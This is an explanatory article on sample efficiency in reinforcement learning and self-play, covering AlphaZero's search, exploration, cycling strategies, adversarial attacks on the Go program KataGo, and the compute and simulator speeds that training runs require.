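# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning and the cost of learning by self-play in simulation

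## What are sample efficiency, simulation and self-play?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. It isn't given the right answers, unlike a program in supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples. A program is more sample-efficient if it needs less trial and error to reach a given level of performance.

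The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games and required an enormous amount of play. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, played 21 million games in training. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional player, at about five games a day, would need 11,500 years to play that many. AlphaZero could do it because its games ran on computers, many at a time. A program learning to control a robot arm or choose medical treatments can't get that many trials unless someone can write a good enough simulation of the arm or the patient.

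### One game and one learning update

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses tic-tac-toe as an example, and the game is small enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The agent is the program that learns, and here it plays crosses. The environment is everything the agent acts on but does not control, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. A state is a situation in which the agent has to choose an action, here a position with crosses to move. An action is placing a cross in an empty square. After each action the environment returns a reward: 1 if the agent has won, −1 if the opponent's reply wins, and 0 otherwise. An environment step is one action and the environment's response to it. An episode is a whole game, from the empty board to the result.

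A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may specify a single action or give each action a probability. A value function, written V, gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows its policy. Every move before the end of the game earns a reward of 0, so the agent needs values to tell a good opening from a bad one.

One common learning rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the value of a state after each step:

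V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and r is the reward. The term in brackets is the error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the result of the step. The learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects, and the discount factor γ sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

Suppose that every position starts with a value of 0, that α is 0.1 and that γ is 1. The agent reaches a position with two crosses in the top row and the third square empty, and wins by happening to try that square. The reward is 1, the finished game has no future value, and the old estimate was 0, so the new value of the position is 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.1. The value of the position one turn earlier is still 0, because the later position's value was 0 when the agent reached it. If a later game takes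 the same path, the earlier position's value rises to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

As the value estimates improve, a policy that favors moves leading to high-valued positions improves too. The agent must still try other moves sometimes, or it will never learn whether one of them is better.

Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so a table can hold a value for each. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network, a function with adjustable weights, estimates the values or chooses the actions. The network can respond to screens it was not trained on.

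### Counting samples

A sample is the record of one environment step. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines an algorithm's sample efficiency, for a given task and score, as 1/S, where S is the number of samples the algorithm needs to reach that score. An algorithm that reaches 500 points after one million samples is twice as sample-efficient as one that needs two million. Another way to compare algorithms is by their scores after a fixed number of samples. Dorner prefers to compare the number of samples because twice the samples means the same in every task, while twice the score has no clear meaning. The second 500 points may be much harder to gain than the first.

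The target score is part of the definition, and the choice of target can determine which learner comes out ahead. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some learners improve quickly and then level off, while others start slowly and finish higher. A low target favours the learners that improve quickly. A learner that never reaches the target has no finite S.

One remedy is to use several targets. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of how pieces of training data influence a learner, sets targets at 90, 95 and 100% of the best score a standard method reaches, then averages the results over the three. It also measures running time separately from data. One of its methods, RINSE, needed less data than a rival in all six test environments but less time in only five.

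### Four costs

Learning by trial and error can use four resources. Real interaction consists of steps in the physical world or with people. Simulated interaction consists of steps in a program that imitates the environment. Computation is the arithmetic needed to choose actions, update the network and run any simulator. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Elapsed time is how long the learning takes from start to finish.

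Two hypothetical learners that must reach the same score show how these can differ. Learner A takes 100,000 steps and uses half a second of computation on each, repeatedly going over its old experience. Learner B takes 10 million steps and uses a thousandth of a second on each. The totals below assume one processor and include both interaction and learning time.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
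| Environment steps | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Computation for learning | 13.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Elapsed time, simulator at 10,000 steps a second | 13.9 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Elapsed time, robot at 10 steps a second | 16.7 hours | 11.7 days |

Learner A is a hundred times as sample-efficient as Learner B, but B needs only a fifth as much computation for learning. B finishes well before A in the simulator but takes more than a week longer than A on the robot.

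*FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on robot control, splits elapsed time in the same way. The simulator determines the time for interaction, and the learning method determines the time for choosing actions and updating the network.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, found this reversal with real algorithms. They trained three on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns from fresh experience and soon discards it. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores its experience and trains on it many times. TD-MPC2 also learns a model of the task and plans with it. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer steps, but PPO often reached it in less time because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once.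 This set-up favoured PPO, since the other two ran in their standard form with a single environment. The result therefore reflects how the algorithms are commonly used more than what they are capable of.

Two methods can take the same number of steps but different amounts of time. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a method called MR.Q with a rival called Newt, at 10 million steps each. MR.Q reached higher scores in less time because Newt also had to train and run a model of its environment. Bista therefore recommends reporting every budget, and warns that a method may look sample-efficient only because its simulator is too simple.

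### Steps, frames, games and years

Researchers count experience in several units. Much of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console that shows 60 frames a second. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) explains that an agent usually chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Readers can therefore misjudge a count of "frames" by a factor of four if the type of frame isn't specified. *Go-Explore* (2019) uses "game frames" for all the frames the console produces and "training frames" for only those on which the agent chooses an action.

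Atari 100k, a widely used benchmark, allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step lasts four frames, so the budget is 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The budget comes from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), whose agent actually took 102,400 steps, or 114 minutes.

Other Atari experiments have been far larger. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), 200 million frames, a common amount of training, equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and the 100 billion frames used by one later agent equal 52.7 years.

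These figures are lengths of play at the console's normal speed, and training may take much less time. According to Dorner, DQN, an Atari agent from 2015, trained on 200 million frames in 9.5 days. In 2019, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play, in 12 hours on tens of specialised chips.

"Years of play" means different things in different estimates. The Atari figures are based on playing day and night, while the 11,500 years for AlphaZero are based on five games a day. Counting games doesn't make tasks comparable either, because a player makes at most five moves in a game of tic-tac-toe, while a game of Go can run to a few hundred.

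### Simulators and learned models

A simulator is a hand-written program that acts as the environment. A chess simulator needs little more than the rules, while one for a walking robot has to calculate forces and collisions. A simulator's throughput is the number of environment steps it simulates per second across all parallel copies.

An Atari emulator on one machine could produce about 7,200 frames a second, 120 times the speed of the console, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014). In training, the agent's calculations and communication between programs slowed this to about 130 actions a second. At five frames an action, that is roughly 11 times the speed of the console.

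Some simulators are slow. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) reports that each step takes seconds in a full simulation of a particle accelerator and hours in a detailed simulation of a detector. At one hour a step, a million steps would take a single computer 114 years. Running steps on the real accelerator instead uses up scarce beam time.

A world model does a similar job to a simulator, but it is a network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows from an action. Nobody has to write down the rules, but its predictions can be wrong. A model-based learner uses a model of the environment, either given or learned, to work out the consequences of actions it has not taken. The tic-tac-toe update above was model-free, since it used only what had happened in the game.

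Kaiser and colleagues' agent, for example, took 102,400 steps in the actual games and 15.2 million in its world model, or about 150 imagined steps for every one in the game. Only the steps in the actual games count toward S, but the imagined steps add to the computation and the elapsed time, both of which Kaiser and colleagues list among the method's limitations. The Atari game was itself a simulator, but it stood in for the real world, and the researchers limited its steps as if each were hard to obtain.

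### Starting from scratch or after pretraining

An agent trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from its own trials. The alternative is pretraining, or training on a large body of recorded data before any trial and error on the task. In accelerator control, for instance, a network may start with what another network learned on a related beamline or in a cruder simulator, and then need fewer new steps.

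Pretraining lowers S partly because S counts only the samples for the new task. It excludes the work of recording the earlier data and the cost of the pretraining computation. Two values of S are comparable only if the learners started with similar knowledge.

In-context learning means adapting to a new task using information in a model's input, such as instructions, examples or the results of earlier attempts, without changing the model's weights. Attempts at the new task still count as interaction.

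### Self-play

Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one network could play both crosses and noughts and learn from both sides of every game. The agent can play millions of games without a human opponent, and its opponents improve as it does. Self-play supplies only the opponent, so training still needs an environment, and the games can go no faster than that environment runs.

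A game program is an unusually good source of experience for an agent. A chess program contains the exact rules of chess, so the agent learns nothing false about the game by playing in it. The program sets up a new board at once, extra processors can run extra copies, and a lost game damages nothing. A robot can gather experience only in real time. After a failed attempt, someone may have to put the objects back or repair the machine, and every additional robot costs money to buy and maintain. At 10 steps a second, one robot would need 11.6 days of continuous work to collect 10 million steps, while a simulator running at 10,000 steps a second would need 17 minutes.

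## How does self-play find policies that nobody taught it?

A program finds new policies through self-play by repeatedly playing against itself, looking ahead for better moves than its first choices, and training its network to favor those moves in later games. AlphaZero is the clearest example because it starts with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each of chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings for all three. The chess network lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship.

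### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and returns probabilities p for the legal moves and a value v. The value estimates the final result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At the start of training the weights are random, so both outputs are meaningless.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree. At every position it takes the move a with the highest total of

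Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

This version of the formula comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), which describes training an AlphaZero-style program on one eight-GPU machine. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached by playing move a from position s. P(s, a) is the probability the network assigns to that move. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that took move a. The constant c, which Braun set to 1.5, controls how much the search explores.

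U is therefore a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as a move collects visits, so the choice depends increasingly on Q. While a move gets no new visits, its bonus grows slowly, because N(s) rises and N(s, a) stays the same.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position to the tree and the network estimates its value. If the game is over, the program uses the exact result instead. It then includes this value in the average for every move along the path, switching the sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

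After a fixed number of simulations, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in an improved policy, π. The program picks its move from π, then searches again for the other side with the same network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used 1,600 simulations a move for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. They describe the search as a "policy improvement operator" because π usually gives much stronger moves than p. Their final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

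At the end of the game the rules give the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program stores each position with its π and with z from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result. The second moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search. The third, scaled by a small constant k, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions.

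The retrained network plays the next games. Its first choices now resemble what previously took a whole search to find, so a new search can start from them and improve on them again. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it met a 55% win rate threshold in a test match against the old one. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights.

### One move worked through

Braun describes a case in which the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply. In an example with invented numbers, move A wins the pawn and has a probability of 0.7, and move B, a quiet alternative, has a probability of 0.3. The constant c is 1.5, Q is 0 for a move with no visits, and √N(s) counts as 1 for the first simulation.

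| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.45 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.45 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.64 | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.69 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | A | −0.6 |

The first simulation stops just after the capture, where the extra pawn makes the position look good. The second goes one move deeper and finds the reply. A's average value falls to −0.2, so the search switches to B. By the sixth simulation, A's bonus has grown enough that the search tries A again and gets the same bad result. If B keeps returning 0.3, the search chooses B in each of the next four simulations.

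After ten simulations A has three visits and B has seven, so π is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the reverse of the network's original probabilities. With those original probabilities, the second term of the loss is 0.95. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network matched π exactly.

The result of the game corrects the value estimate separately. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and training raises v for this position. One win is weak evidence, since a blunder 30 moves later may have decided the game. The estimate becomes reliable only after many games that pass through similar positions.

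### An opponent that improves with the learner

Beginners who play only against world champions lose every game whatever they try, so they can't learn from the results which of their moves were better. Players who face only much weaker opponents have the same problem, because they win every game. As a rough measure, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99% of the time carries 0.08 bits on average.

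In self-play both sides use the same network, so the games stay roughly even throughout training. A crude attack may work early on because neither side can defend against it. Once the network has learned the defence, the attack stops working and the program has to find something better. AlphaGo Zero's games changed in this way. After three hours of training they centred on capturing stones, like those of a human beginner. After 19 hours the play took account of territory and of which groups could survive, and after 70 hours the games contained several connected battles.

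Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, wanted to train a network from random weights to beat one particular superhuman program. The two were so unequal that the network would lose almost every game at first, so they built a curriculum by hand. The network began against an early version of the program that played without search, and faced a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold.

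An equal opponent doesn't help an agent learn if neither side ever wins. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online war game in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. Two random players almost never capture a base on a full-sized map, so the researchers placed the bases two to six cells apart at first and moved them farther apart over five stages.

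In backgammon, even random play eventually produces a winner, because a checker goes backwards only when the opponent hits it. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned the game by self-play with a temporal-difference rule. Its first games were random and sometimes lasted several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play.

### Trying moves that look bad

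Tesauro warns that in a game without chance, self-play may settle into a narrow range of positions and a "horrible strategy" that works there only because neither side ever plays the moves that would beat it. In backgammon the dice keep producing new positions, but in chess and Go the program has to supply the randomness.

The bonus U is often too small to make the search try an unlikely move on its own. Suppose a move has a probability of 0.001, and its starting value is 0.1 below the total for the best alternative. With c at 1.5, the search tries the move only when 1.5 × 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.1, which takes more than 4,400 simulations, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move.

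AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the position where the search begins. If the noise raises an unlikely move's probability to 0.03, the search can try it after about five simulations. The search soon stops trying the move if its value is bad, but visits it more often if its value is good, and training then raises the move's probability for future games.

Braun's program also varies the starting positions. About half its games begin after a few random moves, and the rest begin from stored positions with promising alternatives still to explore. Most unusual moves are as bad as they look, so the program has to play many of them to find the exceptions.

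### What TD-Gammon and AlphaGo discovered

TD-Gammon changed how experts open in backgammon. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, leaves the checker exposed but builds a strong position if the opponent misses it. TD-Gammon rated it below splitting, which moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

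Players had always been free to split or slot, so the new finding was how the two plays ranked. A 1992 article presented the program's analysis, in which it played out each choice thousands of times with different dice rolls. A few leading players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

The versions of TD-Gammon that played at this level received hand-designed inputs describing board features that experts consider important. A version that received only the positions of the checkers reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games.

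Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo began from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained its first network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from an online Go server. They improved a copy of this network through self-play, then used the improved copy's games to train a value network. AlphaGo's search still took its move probabilities from the human-trained network, which worked better in the search than the self-play copy, although the copy was the stronger player. The researchers attribute this to people considering a wider range of promising moves.

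A later version of AlphaGo with a similar design played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players normally avoid this so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take secure territory underneath. Google estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would have chosen it. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) reports that commentators first took the move for a mistake, but about 100 moves later the stone was in the right place to help AlphaGo win.

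Every professional knew the shoulder hit, but judging it a good move in that position was new. A network trained on human games would have given it a very low probability, so the move's high rating must have come from the search, which used values learned from self-play.

Google gave the same one-in-10,000 estimate for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. People can find such moves too, so one surprising move is limited evidence of what self-play can do.

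AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence because it used no human games. It rediscovered five common joseki, the standard sequences of play in a corner, and later favoured previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

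### Where the loop fails

The loop relies on each new policy being better than the one it beats, but this can fail, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If the current policy always plays rock, training produces one that always plays paper. The next round produces one that always plays scissors, and the round after that returns to rock. Every version beats the one before it in every game, but the policies don't improve.

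Larger games can contain similar cycles. An early attack may beat quick expansion, a solid defence may beat the early attack, and quick expansion may beat the solid defence.

Forgetting makes these circles harder to escape. A network trains mostly on recent games, so once its opponents give up a strategy, it stops seeing examples of how to answer that strategy. Further training can then erase what the network had learned, which lets the old strategy work again. AlphaGo Zero showed no sign of such forgetting in three days of training, and some researchers expected circles to matter less in Go as players got stronger.

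Hidden information also makes self-play harder. In chess the best move depends only on the position, but in poker it also depends on what the opponent will infer from a bet. Betting only with strong hands reveals them, so a good policy must sometimes bluff. A learner that keeps adjusting to its latest opponent can alternate between bluffing too often and too rarely. AlphaZero's search also needs to start from the full position, but a poker player can't see the opponent's cards.

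In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a policy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. This policy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy alone. With three or more players, an equilibrium policy loses this guarantee because the others can combine against the player using it. A policy trained with copies of itself may also do badly with partners who play differently.

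Plain self-play can work even when some information is hidden. In the war game, players see only their own territory and the cells next to it. Straka and colleagues trained an agent only against its current policy, with an extra term in the loss that kept its choices varied. The agent ranked first on the public two-player ladder for ten weeks and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The researchers left learning in the game's team and free-for-all versions for later work.

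### Training against many opponents

The usual remedy for circles and forgetting is to keep old opponents in training. The first AlphaGo trained its self-play network against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Fictitious play is more systematic and trains each new policy against the average of all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches one-third of each choice, and no strategy can do better than break even against it.

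The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method builds a population of policies. In each round, it finds an equilibrium mixture of the current population, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a league with three kinds of player. The main agents were trained to beat all players in the league, including old versions. The main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and the league exploiters were trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

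All of these methods need many more games. A policy that must beat 20 opponents needs enough games against each of them, and in PSRO each of the 20 also comes from its own training run. If one run takes a million games, the population takes 20 million. Finding the mixture requires win rates for all 190 pairs, which takes another 190,000 games at 1,000 per pair. AlphaStar's exploiters also needed games, though their only purpose was to improve the main agents.

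Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation used by population methods is necessary. Straka and colleagues cite studies in which carefully tuned plain self-play matched or beat these methods on standard tests with hidden information. Their own agent's wins against people support the view that plain self-play is enough. But beating people is an incomplete test, because an opponent trained to find a policy's weaknesses may find some that people never do.

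### Exploitability and the attacks on Go programs

Exploitability measures how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game, it is that opponent's average payoff minus the minimax value, which is what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the minimax value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability is 0.25. Choosing all three equally often gives an exploitability of 0.

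Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can instead train an attacker against a fixed policy and use the attacker's results to set a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. The attackers could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, but a simple rule about passing stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

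The new attacker won 97.3% of its games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to play far better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker was otherwise a poor player, so the results were circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

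KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. This stopped the original attacker, but not a retrained one. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

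| Go program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

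Each row has a different attacker, so the figures don't measure steady progress or decline. The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. Another attacker beat the program with nine rounds of training in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. A separate attack that didn't involve rings beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions by getting it to give away two stones.

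KataGo had played millions of games without learning to judge a shape that a human novice can learn to defend against from a short explanation. The transformer also lost games this way, so the convolutional network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never creates the positions that would expose it. They haven't ruled out a more general weakness of neural networks, and they didn't test programs trained with PSRO or a league.

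Training on many more attacks might close the gap, since learning to defend against any one attack takes little computation. But finding attacks takes much more. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, and all the attackers were still using variations on the ring.

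## How much simulation does self-play use, and why does its speed matter?

The best-known self-play programs trained on millions of games, or the equivalent of thousands of years of play. The table lists the main runs from 1995 to 2019. A GPU is a graphics processor, and a TPU is Google's chip for neural networks.

| Program and game | Self-play | Machines | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1995), backgammon | 1.5 million games | One workstation | – |
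| AlphaGo Zero (2017), Go | 29 million games | 64 GPUs for network updates, plus self-play machines | 40 days |
| AlphaZero (2017), Go | 21 million games | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for updates | 34 hours |
| AlphaZero (2017), chess | 44 million games | The same | 9 hours |
| OpenAI Five (2019), Dota 2 | About 45,000 years | 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores at one stage | 10 months |
| AlphaStar (2019), StarCraft II | About 13,300 years, by one estimate | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents | 44 days |

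AlphaZero's chess run took twice as many games as its Go run but about a quarter of the time, because a search took 40 milliseconds in chess and 200 milliseconds in Go. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, about 54,000 times faster than real time. AlphaStar's 13,300 years of self-play were in addition to its earlier training on recorded human games.

### Cheaper runs

In 2026 Braun trained a chess program from random weights in 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards. It played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion search simulations. The simulation count is an estimate that assumes 500 new simulations for each of the 209 million positions in the training data. Renting the machine cost $43.20, or 72 cents an hour.

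The program reached an Elo rating of 3,251 with 100,000 simulations a move, which takes under five seconds, and 1,658 without search. These ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed limit on its search. The strongest Stockfish setting on that scale is rated about 400 points higher. AlphaZero played about 14 times as many chess games in training, but it was tested against an older Stockfish with a time limit, so the two results don't show how much strength the program lost by training on fewer games.

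Stratego allows a better comparison. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a program called Ataraxos by self-play, without human games. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Only Niemeijer could adapt to his opponent over the 20 games.

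Ataraxos played 163 million games, or 208 billion environment steps, in a week on 16 data-centre GPUs. Training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier program played about 30 times as many games and used 500 times as much computation, or about 17 times as much per game, but never reached the level of the best humans.

Ataraxos needed fewer games partly because it used a method to stop self-play from going in circles, which can happen when information is hidden. It made large changes to its policy early in training, with a strong penalty for becoming too predictable, then reduced the size of the changes and the penalty together. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too fast gave quick early gains but left a policy that had little capacity to learn further and was often easy to exploit.

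Published figures for cost and compute often cover only the successful run. Braun's $43.20 excludes development and testing. Straka and colleagues list 3,550 GPU-hours for their experiments on the war game Generals.io, of which the final agent accounts for only 672.

### From steps to elapsed time

The elapsed time for simulation is

T = N / (n × f)

where N is the number of steps needed, n is the number of parallel copies, and f is the number of steps each copy runs per second. The product n × f is the simulator's throughput.

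AlphaZero spends almost all its computation evaluating positions with the network, so N counts evaluations. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, and the program ran 800 simulations before each one. The Go run therefore needed 21 million games × 200 moves × 800 simulations, or about 3.4 trillion evaluations. At one evaluation per millisecond, a single copy would take 107 years.

These inputs are approximate. A typical game of Go lasts about 200 moves, and a simulation that reaches a finished game needs no evaluation. One evaluation per millisecond is also too slow, since AlphaZero ran its 800 simulations in 200 milliseconds. At that speed, a single copy of the program would take 27 years. To finish in 34 hours, AlphaZero had to play about 6,900 games at once, or 1.4 per self-play chip.

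Running copies of a simulation in parallel shortens the elapsed time without reducing the total computation. AlphaZero's self-play still used 5,000 chips for 34 hours, or 170,000 chip-hours. Parallelism also sped up Atari research, where the first large gains came from using hundreds of processor cores at once. Dorner calculates that MuZero processed 1,900 times as many frames per second in 2019 as DQN had in 2015.

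### What extra copies cannot speed up

The formula treats all N steps as if they could run at once. In self-play, each policy has to learn from games played by the policies before it. A billion copies of an untrained network, playing one game each, would produce a billion random games. Training therefore alternates between playing and updating, and the time is closer to

T = K × (M / (n × f) + u)

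where K is the number of rounds, M is the number of steps collected in each round, and u is the time needed to update the network. With unlimited throughput the first term in the brackets disappears, but K × u remains.

*DriveZero* (2026), a study of automated driving, ran 196,608 simulated worlds on 96 GPUs and collected about 21.6 million steps in each round of training. It completed 2,400 rounds in about 21 hours, or one every 31 seconds. Doubling the number of worlds would double the data per round, but the rounds would still have to run one after another. The extra data would save time only if training then needed fewer rounds.

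Larger batches of data allow fewer rounds, up to a point. Each update averages the changes computed from many samples, and the random error in that average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the error. Once the error is small, more samples barely change the direction of the update.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) approximates the progress from one update as B / (B + b) of the maximum possible for a single update, where B is the batch size and b measures how much the gradient varies between samples. If b is one million, a batch of one million samples achieves 50% of the maximum, and a batch of ten million achieves 91%. Another tenfold increase, to 100 million, achieves 99%, which is only 9% more progress per update.

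Small batches have a drawback too, because they leave much of a GPU idle. In Braun's chess system, larger training batches used the hardware better but gave fewer updates for the same number of positions. Braun therefore chose a batch size of 2,048 positions for its effect on learning as well as for speed.

The moves in a single game also have to be played in order, so at 200 milliseconds a move, a 200-move game of Go takes 40 seconds no matter how many other games are running.

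### How to build a fast simulator

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units and works best when they all do the same operation on different data. Simulating thousands of copies of a game at once can therefore use far more of the GPU's capacity than simulating one.

Straka and colleagues rewrote an earlier Generals.io simulator for this kind of hardware. The old simulator ran at 8,800 frames per second on a machine with 64 processor threads, where a frame is one turn of one game. The new one ran at 684,000 frames per second on the same machine and 42.8 million on a single data-centre GPU. Rewriting the simulator made it 78 times faster, and running it on the GPU made it another 63 times faster.

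| Copies on the GPU | Frames per second, all copies | Frames per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1,024 | 8.8 million | 8,600 |
| 16,384 | 31.4 million | 1,900 |
| 262,144 | 42.8 million | 163 |

Each copy runs slower as the GPU fills up, so the last 16-fold increase in copies raises total speed by only about a third. Doubling the number of copies from there would exceed the GPU's memory.

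Leaving out images saves much more work. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that driving simulators with realistic images run at only tens of frames per second. Faster simulators give the network numbers for the position, size and speed of each car and the shape of the nearby road. The simulator then doesn't have to draw images, and the network doesn't have to interpret them.

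Moving data can take longer than calculating it. Many older simulators run on the CPU and send every observation to the GPU, where the network runs, then wait for the actions to come back. *CRESSim-Neo* (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the physics, observations and rewards of a surgical-robot simulator in the GPU's memory, where the learning program can read them without copying. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego simulator saves memory by storing a compact history of each game and reconstructing past observations when they are needed for training.

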